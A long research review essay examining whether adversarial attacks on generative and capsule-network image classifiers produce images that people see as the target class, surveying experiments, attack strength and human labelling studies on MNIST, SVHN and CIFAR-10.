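*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that ordinary autoencoders, which have an encoder and a decoder but no penalty on unusual codes, can accurately reconstruct inputs unlike their training data. A linear autoencoder that compresses its data to two numbers perfectly reconstructs every point on a plane. The plane is infinite but the training data covers only a patch of it, so points arbitrarily far from the data can have zero reconstruction error. The paper also gives a similar example for a simple nonlinear network and describes autoencoders that reconstruct points in the empty space between two clusters of data.

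A VAE's penalty on unusual codes should help, because it grows as r²/2 with a code's distance r from the most ordinary one. But the squared pixel distance is divided by 2σ², so when σ is small, a slightly better reconstruction can outweigh the penalty for a very unusual code. Schott and colleagues report that the reconstruction term mostly dominates the score for clean images. The short codes in ABS are probably a large part of why attacks on it draw the other class. With the longer codes that Chen, Xie and Zhu tried, a change toward the best reconstruction from the VAE for 3s needn't look like a 3.

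#### Measuring what people look at

Squared pixel distance is a crude measure of similarity. Shifting a vertical stroke one pixel wide and ten pixels long sideways by one pixel turns ten pixels black and ten white. That is an L2 distance of about 4.5, yet hardly anyone would notice the change. The half-bright bar from the previous section, which could close the top of a 4, has a distance of only about 2.2. The codes can account for some shifts, since the VAE has seen digits in slightly different positions, but any remaining difference counts fully toward the distance.

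Voráček and Hein also try the LPIPS distance, which compares two images by the activations they cause in a fixed neural network, weighted to fit human judgements of similarity. LPIPS agrees better with human perception than pixel distance does, and the triangle-inequality bound still applies if LPIPS also measures the attacker's change. But the gradient with respect to the pixels now passes through a neural network, so it is no longer simply the difference between two images.

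In photographs, the background is a larger problem. Squared distance sums the squared errors over all pixels with equal weight. Suppose a photograph has 3,000 background values, and the model for one class reconstructs each with an error of 0.05 while the model for another has an error of 0.06. The background then contributes 3.3 to the difference in squared distance. Twenty values from a feature that distinguishes the classes, which one model reconstructs perfectly and the other misses by 0.4 each, contribute 3.2. The attacker can therefore gain about as much by adjusting the background as by changing the object. MNIST is unusually easy because its background is always black, and Srinivas and colleagues use it as an example of a task with no distracting parts.

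Training does little to correct this. According to *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016), an ImageNet label, which is one of 1,000 classes, carries about 0.003 bits of information per pixel for a 32-by-32 image. Giving the model the label barely improved its likelihood, although the images it generated looked much better. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about classification. With ten classes, a model that ignores the label loses at most log 10 ≈ 2.3 in log-likelihood, while the log-likelihood of a whole image is in the thousands. Training can therefore greatly increase a model's likelihood without making it better at telling the classes apart.

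Fetaya and colleagues construct a counterexample showing that a generative model can fail these conditions even when it is almost perfect on average. Most points of class A lie in a thin shell around a ball. A few lie inside the ball, where points of class B are even rarer. The model describes class B correctly but spreads class A evenly over the ball and the shell. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of that volume is in the shell, so the model assigns class A almost no probability inside the ball and labels any point there as B.

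Points inside the ball are so rare that this mistake barely affects the model's fit, but nearly every A in the shell is a short distance from the ball. An attacker can therefore fool the model on about half of all data points without changing their true class, and the model assigns the attacked points a higher likelihood. A Gaussian decoder wouldn't allow the sudden jump in likelihood at the edge of the ball, so the example doesn't apply directly to ABS, but it rules out any general guarantee based only on how well a generative model fits its data.

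## Does this hold for all generative classifiers?

This does not hold for all generative classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues found a counterexample in 2014, four years before ABS. They were testing the idea that generative training protects a model by teaching it what real inputs look like, so that it is confident only about those. They used a deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model in which pixels and hidden units all influence one another. It misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST digits, but 97.5% after the fast gradient sign method had moved the pixels by 0.25.

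Goodfellow and colleagues chose this model because an attacker can differentiate its procedure for inferring the label. The model also needs no separate discriminative classifier, so the generative model itself must have failed. They concluded that being generative isn't enough to make a model resistant to adversarial examples, though some other form of generative training might be.

They didn't show these attacked digits or ask anyone to label them. Still, very few can have turned into other digits, so most of the 97.5% were almost certainly ordinary adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that people easily read digits altered by this much, and even with a budget of 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues' automated attempts to turn one digit into another succeeded only 21% of the time.

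The explanation for ABS depends on finding the best 4 and the best 9 the model can generate and comparing both with the image. The Boltzmann machine doesn't do this, so its gradient needn't be a difference between two digits.

The same paper includes a radial basis function network, which isn't a generative classifier but is closer to ABS in this respect. It responds strongly only to inputs near a stored template. The same attack gave it an error rate of 55.4%, but its average confidence on the mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The attack moved the digits away from the right template but not close to a wrong one. Whether a model's score falls with distance from a picture may matter more here than whether the model is generative.

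### What about other classifiers built from VAEs?

The classifiers most similar to ABS are the "deep Bayes" classifiers of Li and colleagues, which are also VAEs that measure reconstruction error by squared pixel distance. The main difference is that an encoder produces ten codes per class and the classifier averages over them, which is much faster than ABS's search. On MNIST, their codes have 64 numbers, while ABS's have eight.

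Li and colleagues attacked these classifiers with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which looks for a small change that flips the label. They showed a sample of the resulting digits, with red boxes around those they found significantly ambiguous. In their view, the attack succeeded mainly by producing such digits, which lie on the perceptual boundary between the old and new classes.

This is the closest thing to a replication of the ABS result, and it has the same weakness, since the authors judged the images themselves. The boxes also show that they didn't consider every attacked digit ambiguous.

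They also built a detector that flags predictions whose class probabilities are unusual for the predicted class, and it caught more than 95% of these attacks. This may look like more objective evidence, but it doesn't show whether people find the images ambiguous. The attack aims for an image on which the wrong class is barely ahead, so the classifier's top probabilities will be close whatever the image looks like to people.

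The ambiguous digits don't quite fit the explanation in the previous section. These classifiers have long codes, taken from an encoder that an attacker could fool, yet the authors still saw blends of two digits. Perhaps the conditions are less strict for images as simple as MNIST's. Or a stronger attack might have found smaller and less meaningful changes. Fetaya and colleagues later pointed out that Li and colleagues had not tried the Boundary Attack.

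Li and colleagues also found that attacks computed for one generative version were fairly effective against the others, but not against discriminative classifiers built from similar parts. This is what one would expect if the attacks exploit something the generative models share. That could be the strokes that distinguish two digits, or equally a common weakness.

The results look different on photographs. Li and colleagues used only the airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, partly because two of their generative classifiers were less than 50% accurate on the full ten-class dataset. Fooling the generative classifiers took larger and more visible changes than fooling the discriminative ones. But at large L-infinity budgets, the attacks added noise that did not make a frog look more like an airplane, and Li and colleagues describe the attacked photographs as significantly distorted and thus "not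 ambiguous".

Their likelihood-based detectors also missed L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.1, even though the distortion was visible. Li and colleagues suspect that squared pixel distance is a poor fit for photographs.

They then trained generative classifiers on features from VGG16, a pretrained discriminative network, instead of on pixels. These classifiers reached about 90% accuracy on all ten classes and were more robust than VGG16 alone. Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, also put a generative classifier on top of a pretrained discriminative network, and reported robustness against white-box attacks without adversarial training.

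In hybrids like these, the generative part reconstructs features instead of an image. The attacker still has to change pixels, so the gradient must pass back through the discriminative network. So a hybrid can be robust even if attacks on it don't resemble the other class, and we can't tell from accuracy figures whether they do.

### Flow models on digits and photographs

Some of these problems might come from the VAE's approximations, which a flow model avoids. A flow model turns each image into a code of the same size through reversible steps, so its likelihood can be computed exactly. Fetaya and colleagues gave each class its own cluster of codes, so the class whose cluster best fits an image's code has the highest likelihood.

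When they trained such a model for likelihood alone, it classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. To reach 83% to 84%, they had to add a classification loss or treat part of the code specially, and the likelihood became slightly worse. The models they attacked were therefore trained partly discriminatively.

Their system also had a detector that rejected images with a low likelihood, which matters for their claim that the models are robust on MNIST. Within an L2 budget of 1.5, Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the classifier on every digit, but the detector caught 99% to 100% of these attacks. When the attacker also tried to avoid detection, 14% to 17% of the attacks succeeded. The Boundary Attack never succeeded when it had to fool both the classifier and the detector. Without the detector, the flow model looks easier to fool than ABS, whose median distance was 2.3.

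On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack fooled both the classifier and the detector on every image, with an L2 budget of only 33/255, or about 0.13. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Spread evenly, the change to each number is

0.13 / √3072 ≈ 0.0023

This is about 0.6 of a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. If the attacker instead puts the whole perturbation into a single number, one colour of one pixel changes by 13% of its range. Nobody asked people to label these images, but no one would mistake the altered frog for an airplane. The attacks on this generative classifier therefore produce ordinary adversarial examples.

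#### Blends that the model takes for real photographs

To find out why the two datasets differ so much, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes. At the midpoint, each pixel is the average of the two originals. On MNIST, the likelihood fell as the blend moved away from either original. Every blend along the way passed the detector in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs.

On CIFAR-10, the detector accepted every blend of all 1,179 image pairs, although it rejected about a fifth of the real test images at the same threshold. On average, the blends had slightly higher likelihoods than real images. An attacker can therefore move from an airplane toward a frog without the detector rejecting any image along the way. To a person, the images in between would look like double exposures, not like something that could be either a frog or an airplane.

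The class label also has little effect on whether an image's likelihood is unusual under the model. If the log-likelihood of the best class exceeds that of each of the nine others by 14, the classifier gives that class a probability above 99.999%. (Fetaya and colleagues put this gap at about 6, apparently because they used base-10 logarithms.) But log-likelihoods vary between images by far more than this, so a frog paired with the label "airplane" can still have a normal likelihood for an airplane, even if the classifier gives "frog" a probability of almost 1.

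#### Digits in front of photographs

Fetaya and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how much of an image the label explains. The average of all 4s in MNIST predicts most of the pixels in an image labeled 4. But a photograph labeled "cat" could show the cat in many different positions and poses.

They tested this by replacing only the black background of MNIST digits with grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs. The blends then had likelihoods as high as those of real images, as they had on CIFAR-10. Difficulty in recognising the object can't be the cause here, because the classifier still reached 98% accuracy on the digits.

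This supports the concern that backgrounds can outweigh the features people look at. However, Fetaya and colleagues report blends, not attacks, for this dataset. We don't know whether an attack on such a classifier would still add parts of another digit or mostly change the background.

### Does a better generative model help?

The flow models were mediocre classifiers of photographs, and their likelihoods were clearly wrong for blends. Better models might have more meaningful adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, tested a model without either defect. (Lukas Schott was also the first author of the ABS paper.)

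A score-based model is closely related to a diffusion model. It learns to remove small amounts of noise at every noise level, which makes it possible to compute an image's likelihood by following how the image gradually turns into pure noise. Zimmermann and colleagues trained one network for all ten classes, with the label as an additional input. Separate networks for each class, as in ABS, had been unstable and overfitted, since each was trained on only a tenth of the data.

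The model classified 95.04% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, almost as many as an ordinary network (95.42%). It also had a better likelihood than the earlier generative classifiers, and it usually gave blends a lower likelihood than real images.

It still misclassified every attacked image, both with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and with an L2 budget of 0.5. The L2 budget allows an average change of about 2.3 brightness steps per pixel value, which is far too little to turn one object into another. Zimmermann and colleagues attacked only 216 images, but if even 2% of all images could withstand the attack, the chance of all 216 attacks succeeding would be only about 1%.

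The high likelihood of blends therefore can't be the main reason why generative classifiers fail on photographs, as Zimmermann and colleagues also conclude. They suggest instead that the classifiers fail because pixel distance matches human perception poorly on photographs and because the model's code is as large as the image. The second suggestion is based on Chen, Xie and Zhu's finding that ABS becomes easier to fool with longer codes.

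Li and colleagues' results on airplanes and frogs fit this suggestion. Their codes had only 128 numbers, and projected gradient descent with a larger L-infinity budget of 0.05 left accuracy at 67% to 84%. But their attacker had only one wrong class to aim for, while Zimmermann and colleagues' had nine. Li and colleagues also tested only images that all their models had initially classified correctly. So the comparison is weak evidence that code length made the difference.

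#### Keeping the reconstructions within the class

Ju and Wagner's E-ABS (2020) extends ABS to more complex images. An Ju's thesis, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, describes two obstacles to extending generative classifiers beyond digits. One is that an overly powerful generator can reconstruct images unlike its training data. The model for 9s, for example, might then best reconstruct an image as something other than a 9. The other is how to measure the similarity between an image and its reconstruction, which the thesis calls critical for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

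Ju reports a method that reduces the first problem and helped extend robust classification from simple digits to structured colour images. A new similarity measure also improved generative classifiers on more complex photographs. These changes address two of the three conditions for meaningful attacks, so the attacks may also have become more meaningful, but better robustness isn't evidence that they did, as the adversarially trained network on MNIST showed.

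#### A discriminative network that also generates

The Joint Energy Model (Grathwohl et al., 2019) combines a generative and a discriminative classifier in one network. It treats an ordinary classifier's pre-softmax score for class y as the logarithm of p(x, y), up to an unknown constant. It learns to model the images as well as their labels.

It had 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison. *Your Classifier Can Do More*, by Jiang, Wang and colleagues, describes such models as far less robust than adversarially trained ones.

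The Joint Energy Model still classifies images as an ordinary network does, so an attacker follows the difference between two network outputs rather than between two reconstructions. Generative training may make this difference look more natural, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Researchers have compared the model's answers with human answers, but only on images designed to make classifiers disagree, not on images from an ordinary attack.

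### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models generate far more convincing photographs than the VAEs in ABS, and an existing diffusion model can classify images without further training. Like ABS, it compares the image with a reconstruction for each class, but it produces each reconstruction by denoising a noisy copy of the image instead of searching for the best latent code.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, say these classifiers are adversarially robust, citing Chen and colleagues (2024), and have high "error consistency" with people, citing Jaini and colleagues (2024). Error consistency measures how much more often two observers are right or wrong on the same images than their accuracies alone would predict.

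This makes it more plausible that the classifier relies on similar features, but doesn't show what an attack would do. An attacker looks for whichever change works best, including changes that never occur in the images used to compare the classifier with people. A diffusion classifier could make human-like mistakes on every natural image and still be sensitive to a faint pattern that people can't see.

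Robustness to small changes doesn't show that a classifier's adversarial examples are semantically meaningful either. Evaluations on CIFAR-10 often use an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which is unlikely to be enough to turn one object into another. If the classifier withstands the attack, there's no adversarial example to inspect. To find out whether the attacks are meaningful, researchers would have to increase the budget until the label flips, then show people the resulting images.

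#### Why can an attack look weaker than it is?

Diffusion classifiers are also hard to attack properly, for two reasons. The first is that their scores depend on the random noise the classifier adds, so a gradient computed with one sample of noise may be a poor guide to the next.

Suppose that brightening a pixel reduces the score of the correct class by 1 on average, but that the effect varies between noise samples with a standard deviation of 5. From a single sample, the attacker chooses the right direction only 58% of the time. If all pixels are like this one, the wrong choices cancel most of the right ones, and the step has 16% of the effect it could have. By averaging the gradient over 100 samples, the attacker gets 98% of the directions right and 95% of the effect. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. (An attack with many small steps also averages over the noise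 to some extent.)

The second reason is the number of steps needed to classify an image. To get an exact gradient, the attacker has to trace the effect of each pixel through all of them, which takes a lot of memory and time. For Zimmermann and colleagues' score-based model, one forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, so a 40-step attack would take 60 hours. Researchers may be tempted to use fewer attack steps, fewer images or an approximate gradient, all of which can make the evaluation less reliable.

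*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) shows what can go wrong with a related kind of classifier, a small discriminative one trained on features from inside a diffusion model. It isn't a generative classifier, since it never compares likelihoods, but it also adds random noise to each image.

One of their classifiers had 73% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Ten steps of projected gradient descent didn't reduce this, but twenty steps reduced it to 39%. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, accuracy was 56%. That is odd, because an image should count as withstanding AutoAttack only if it withstands every attack, and one of these attacks reduced accuracy to 44% when they ran it separately.

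Randomness is a likely cause, though differences in settings or in the images tested could also contribute. Huang and colleagues report that the robust accuracy of this approach drops substantially when the attacker averages over the noise. They also found that diffusion features with the noise held fixed were more robust to small changes than an ordinary network, but not competitive with adversarial training.

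RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that use randomness or an optimization loop at test time, because attacks designed for a specific defence often break them. ABS wouldn't qualify, since it optimizes its codes for every image. Li and colleagues' classifiers also use random codes, but their gradients clearly helped the attacker. White-box projected gradient descent left one MNIST classifier with 4.0% accuracy, while an attack that could only estimate gradients from the scores left it with 68.2%. Blocked gradients are therefore an unlikely explanation for its robustness. However, a different gradient attack reduced the accuracy of another of their classifiers from 31% to 5%, so even a useful gradient doesn't guarantee that the first attack tried is close to the strongest.

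As with ABS, a weak attack without a fixed budget could make the results look more meaningful than they are. Before showing people attacked images from a diffusion classifier, researchers should average over the noise and check that more attack steps don't find smaller changes.

### Who has looked at the attacked images?

None of these researchers report asking people to label the images from attacks on their classifiers. This is what the available evidence on appearance consists of:

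| Classifier | Images | Appearance of successful attacks | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | MNIST | Often like the beginnings of another digit | Authors' eye |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | MNIST | Not shown, but digits altered this much are usually readable | Authors' general remark |
| Deep Bayes VAEs | MNIST | Some digits ambiguous between two classes | Authors' eye |
| Deep Bayes VAEs | Airplanes and frogs | Visibly distorted, but not ambiguous at large budgets | Authors' eye |
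| Flow models | MNIST | Not described | None |
| Flow models | CIFAR-10 | Change too small to see | Size of the budget |
| Score-based model | CIFAR-10 | Change too small to alter the object | Size of the budget |
| Diffusion classifiers | Photographs | Unknown | No known labelling study |

A labelling study of attacks on the flow and score-based models on CIFAR-10 would probably only confirm that people still see the original object. It would be more useful for the VAE classifiers on MNIST, where the only evidence that attacks are meaningful is the judgement of researchers who knew which digit the classifier had reported.

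## Do people give attacked images the label the classifier gives?

In the most direct labelling study of this kind, reported in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, people gave most of the SVHN house-number images from one type of attack the same label as the classifier. The classifier was a capsule network, which is related to generative classifiers but isn't one. It picks a label discriminatively, then redraws the image from that label as a check. The study included only attacks that had fooled the classifier and passed its checks, so the result doesn't describe attacks on it in general.

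### A classifier that redraws the image

Each unit in an ordinary network outputs a single number. A capsule network groups its units into capsules, and each capsule outputs a vector of several numbers. The last layer has one capsule per class. The length of that capsule's vector indicates whether the class is present, and the direction describes features of the particular example, such as the slant of a digit. The network's prediction is the class whose capsule has the longest vector, called the winning capsule.

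A decoder then reconstructs the image using only the numbers in the winning class's capsule. Training rewards both correct labels and reconstructions that are close to the input.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, describe ABS as "in some ways the opposite" of their capsule network approach. ABS gets its label by comparing images, whereas a capsule network chooses the label first and the reconstruction has no influence on it. An attacker who only wants to change the capsule network's label doesn't have to make the image look like the target class, because the gradient of the label passes through a discriminative network. The target class's appearance matters only if the attacker also wants the reconstruction to match the input.

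In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) used the reconstructions to detect attacks. If the network mistakes a 4 for a 9, the decoder reconstructs the image from the capsule for 9s, and the reconstruction should differ visibly from the input. Their detector flags an image if its L2 distance from the reconstruction exceeds a threshold, which they set so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean images.

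The detector works well as long as the attacker ignores it. In Qin and colleagues' tests on MNIST, projected gradient descent made the capsule network report a randomly chosen wrong digit 86% of the time, and the detector caught essentially all of these attacks. When the attacker also tried to keep the reconstruction close to the image, the success rate fell to 50.7%, but 33.7% of all attempts fooled the network without being flagged. On SVHN, this second attack fooled the network in 82.0% of attempts, and 79.2% of all attempts fooled it without being flagged.

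By these figures, the detector is nearly useless on SVHN, but if the undetected images really show the target digit, it was right not to flag them.

### Early evidence from looking at the images

Frosst and colleagues attacked ten random SVHN digits to make the classifier label them 0, and several of the resulting images looked like 0s. But the attack took 100 steps of 0.01 each, which is enough to turn a black pixel white and so to draw any digit, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

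Their comparison on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, is more informative. They used the same attack on a capsule network and on two ordinary convolutional networks with decoders attached, trying to make each network classify other items as trousers. Among the successful attacks, only those on the capsule network produced images that looked like trousers. The attack never made the capsule network classify a shoe as trousers.

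Qin and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel value by at most 25/255, or about 0.1. In a random sample of successful, undetected attacks on SVHN, many of the attacked images for the capsule network still resembled the target digit. The researchers rarely saw this with ordinary networks.

They also compared attack success rates for every pair of source and target classes on Fashion-MNIST. They argue that it should be easier to make a sensible classifier misclassify a shirt as a T-shirt than a bag as a sweater. For the capsule network, success varied a lot between pairs and was higher for classes that look alike. The ordinary networks didn't show this pattern.

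This evidence doesn't require anyone to judge the attacked images, although Qin and colleagues still judged by eye which classes look alike. The comparison with ordinary networks is also somewhat unfair. Attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time on the capsule network but 94.6% of the time on one of the ordinary networks, and a rate that high leaves little room for differences between pairs of classes.

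It is also unclear how much of the resemblance comes from the attack. An attacker who has to make the decoder reproduce an image from the capsule for 0s may draw a 0 simply because that is what the decoder can produce. Latent Descent raised a similar problem for ABS. Qin and colleagues attribute the resemblance to capsule networks, but the corresponding passage of Qin's 2020 dissertation, *Detecting, Diagnosing, Deflecting and Designing Adversarial Attacks*, attributes it to attacks that take the reconstruction into account. Both may be necessary, since the same kind of attack rarely produced convincing digits on ordinary networks with decoders.

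### From detecting attacks to deflecting them

In a talk that Synced (2019) covered in November 2019, Nicholas Frosst presented a newer aim, which was to force attackers to produce images that resemble the target class. Most defences instead try to keep the original label or flag the attack. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* introduced the term "deflected" for attacks that end in such images. Whether the classifier's label still counts as a mistake in these cases is a separate question.

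The new model flags an image if it fails any of three checks:

- The reconstruction from the winning capsule must be close enough to the image. This is the original detector.
- No other class's capsule may give a closer reconstruction.
- The network must give the reconstruction the same label as the image.

Qin illustrates the last check with an image of a 4 that an attack makes the network classify as a 3. The decoder reconstructs the image from the capsule for 3s, but the network classifies the reconstruction as a 4, so the check detects the attack. Training now also penalises such mismatches, which encourages the decoder to produce reconstructions that the network assigns to the same class as the input.

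The second check makes the model much more like a generative classifier. In the ABS notation, an attacked 4 can pass as a 9 only if ‖G_9 − x‖ is smaller than ‖G_4 − x‖, where G_9 and G_4 are now the capsule reconstructions. But the capsule network computes the capsule's numbers in a single pass instead of searching for the best 4, so an attacker may be able to corrupt them, as with a VAE classifier that relies on its encoder.

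The model also has background capsules, which aren't tied to any class and are always available to the decoder. On SVHN there are 15 of them with four numbers each, so the decoder gets 60 numbers from the background capsules and only four from the winning class. The background capsules help with photographs, where the decoder can't infer the colour of the wall from the digit's class. But they could also let the decoder draw much of a 4 while the capsule for 9s is winning. The third check should catch some of these cases.

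To test the model, the researchers built an attack that accounts for all three checks. Each step changes the image twice. The first change makes the target label more likely, as in ordinary projected gradient descent. The second moves the winning reconstruction closer to the image and the other classes' reconstructions further from it, and makes the network more likely to label the winning reconstruction as the target. The attacker can weight these three aims differently, but the total change to the image must stay within the budget.

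### What people answered

The labelling study used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Five people labelled each of the 1,500 images, with no time limit. The L-infinity budget was 16/255, meaning each pixel value could change by at most 16 brightness steps.

People chose the target class in 69.7% of cases for black-box attacks that fooled the capsule model and passed its checks, compared with 14.3% for an ordinary network. They chose it less often for white-box attacks on the capsule model than for black-box ones.

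This is stronger evidence than the ABS paper offers, because the judgments come from outsiders rather than the researchers. People also often chose the new class outright, a stronger result than the minimal attacks on ABS could be expected to produce.

A change of 16 steps per pixel can be enough to turn one house number into another, because many house numbers are blurry or faint. If a stroke is only 30 steps brighter than the wall, the attacker can erase it by darkening it by 15 and brightening the wall around it by 15. The attacker can add new strokes the same way, with a contrast of up to 32 steps. The same change would be too small on MNIST, where white strokes differ from the black background by about 255 steps. Qin writes that the deflected images look very different from the originals, and that the researchers compared the pixel values to confirm that the changes stayed within the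 budget.

### How much does the 69.7% show?

The 69.7% applies only to attacks that worked. Black-box attacks got the model to report the target class in 28.7% or 37.0% of attempts, depending on the attack. Even if the checks had caught none of these and the 69.7% held for both attacks, only 20% to 26% of attempts would have produced an image that people label as the target. The study therefore shows that successful attacks often turn one digit into another, but not that most attempts do.

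The filter may also explain part of the difference from the ordinary network. The three checks are meant to remove images that don't resemble the reported class. An ordinary network has no reconstructions to check, so its successful attacks include images that such a filter might have removed. The 69.7% applies to the classifier and its checks together, and the classifier alone might do much worse.

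#### Black-box attacks are the easier case

In Qin and colleagues' earlier experiments, the black-box attacker trained a substitute with the same architecture as the real model, attacked the substitute, and tried the resulting images on the real model. Such an image fools the real model only if it exploits something that both networks respond to. The strokes of the target digit are an obvious candidate, while an attack that relies on a peculiarity of the substitute's parameters is unlikely to transfer.

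A white-box attacker can look for the model's peculiarities, so it makes sense that people gave the target label to fewer white-box attacks. This comparison is the more important one for judging what the model has learned, because if the model relied only on features people use, knowing its parameters shouldn't help an attacker find images that fool the model but not people.

#### Some crops already contain the target

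SVHN images are crops from photographs of whole house numbers, so digits next to the labelled one are often visible. Suppose a crop from the number 28 is centred on the 2 and the attack's target label is 8. Fading the 2 slightly may be enough to make both the network and a person label the crop 8, even though the attack didn't draw an 8.

If every crop showed one neighbouring digit and targets were random, the neighbour would match the target in roughly 10% of attempts. Even if all of these attempts succeeded, they would make up 27% to 35% of the successful black-box attacks. This is well below 69.7%, so neighbouring digits probably can't explain the whole result. But some crops show two neighbours, which could raise the share, and the checks could raise it further by removing other attacks. Distinguishing digits the attack created from digits already in the crop would require people's labels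 for the same crops before the attack.

The 14.3% for the ordinary network is surprisingly high for attacks that are supposed to leave the digit unchanged. Neighbouring digits might also explain some of it.

#### What happened to images that people disagreed about?

Five people labelled each image, so the reported percentages depend on how the researchers combined the labels. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* doesn't make clear whether the percentages are shares of all the images or only of those that all five people labelled the same way.

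Leaving out images that people disagree on could change the result a lot. Suppose people agree unanimously on 60 of 100 images, and 42 of these get the target label. That is 70% of the unanimous images but only 42% of all images. The other 40, which the 70% figure leaves out, might be ambiguous between the source and target digits, in which case the attacks on them would still be semantically meaningful, or the attack might have made them unreadable.

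### Photographs and stronger attacks

The labelling study covered only SVHN. On CIFAR-10, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* acknowledges that the attacked photographs don't reliably resemble the target class. Frosst and colleagues warned in 2018 that L2 distance is a poor measure of similarity for photographs. Qin and colleagues added that it seems misguided to reconstruct an entire image from a description of one object in it, and the background capsules address only this second problem.

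A better attack might get past the checks without making the image look like the target class. A general reason to suspect this is that *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke all thirteen published defences it examined, even though nearly all had come with tests against attacks designed for them.

Gu, Wu and Tresp (*Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, 2021) developed a stronger attack on capsule networks, in which lower-level capsules vote on the class and a procedure called routing repeatedly adjusts how much each vote counts. They suspected that routing makes the gradients less useful, so their attack skips it and targets the average vote. On SVHN, this reduced a capsule network's accuracy from 34.8% to 8.1%. Some of the apparent robustness of capsule networks was therefore due to weak attacks.

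They also tested the original detector, which only checks the distance to the winning reconstruction. When the attack took the detector into account, the share of attempts that fooled the network undetected rose from 57.8% to 67.1% on MNIST and from 94.7% to 96.8% on SVHN. (These attacks could aim for any wrong digit, so the figures aren't comparable with those for targeted attacks above.)

More worryingly, their version of the detector missed many attacks that weren't designed to avoid it. On MNIST, 33.1% of attempts with ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the network undetected, whereas Qin and colleagues had reported 0% for untargeted attacks. Different training or attack settings may explain the discrepancy, but the detector is evidently less reliable than it first appeared.

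Gu and colleagues did not test their attack on the model that uses three checks, and it might not help much there. Qin describes that model as using only one round of routing. If all votes start with equal weight, as is usual, one round just averages them, so the attack would gain little by skipping it.

The researchers looked at what their attack does to SVHN digits. With 0 as the target and a budget of 12/255, some digits came to look like 0s, while others hardly changed, especially large digits and those with thin strokes. The images looked much the same as those from the older attack. So in this case the stronger attack did not produce less meaningful images, whereas the Boundary Attack had done so for the adversarially trained network on MNIST. But both attacks had the same budget and made changes of similar size, so this wasn't a search for the smallest change that works. The researchers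 also judged the images themselves again.

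## Do attacks on robust discriminative classifiers also change what people see?

Attacks on adversarially trained discriminative networks can also change what people see. In ABS, the formula ties the gradients to pictures of the classes. Adversarially trained networks have no such built-in link, so any resemblance to another class must come from training.

### Large budgets and small ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used projected gradient descent to attack adversarially trained networks, allowing larger changes to the images than in training. The L2 limit on the change was 1 in training and 40 in the attack for ImageNet photographs, 0.314 and 4.7 for CIFAR-10, and 1.5 and 4 for MNIST. The attacked images showed features of another class and often looked like members of it. Attacks with the same limits on ordinary networks only produced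 noisy versions of the original, so the size of the change alone can't explain the result.

A toy example in the same paper suggests why training matters. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label in 95% of cases. Another 10,000 features are faint, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 times the label. A classifier that averages the faint features is right 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 makes it wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained against this attack has to rely on the strong feature. It is only 95% accurate, but an attacker needs a change of at least 1 to cancel that feature.

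The example doesn't show that people use the same strong features. Tsipras and colleagues argue that people also ignore small changes, which makes some overlap likely. They judged the attacked images by eye and didn't run a labelling study.

The stronger attacks that Schott and colleagues ran on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network point the other way. They found changes with little meaning at a median L2 distance of 1.4, where Mądry and colleagues had reported more than 5. The MNIST budget of 4 that Tsipras and colleagues used is almost three times that 1.4. (The networks also differed. Mądry and colleagues had trained theirs only against L-infinity attacks, while Tsipras and colleagues trained a separate network for each norm.)

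Both findings can be true. An attacker who follows the gradient of a robust network for long enough may draw another digit, even though a much smaller, meaningless change would have flipped the classifier's label. An attack with a large budget therefore shows what the gradient looks like, but not how small a change can fool the classifier. A better test is to run strong attacks with a small budget and have people label the results.

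### The photographs that fooled a record-holding classifier

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best classifier is a large adversarially trained network. It is discriminative, although generative models produced seven-eighths of its training images. It classifies 93.68% of clean test images correctly. Under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, its accuracy is 73.71%, so it gets 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong.

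Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images, choosing one of the ten classes for each and marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, was the fourth labeller. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

An image counts as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. All other images are invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues call an invalid image deceptive if most of the labellers made the same mistake as the classifier, and 39% of the invalid images were deceptive.

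| Result of the labelling | Images | Share of the 2,629 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,902 | 72% |
| Invalid and deceptive | about 284 | 11% |
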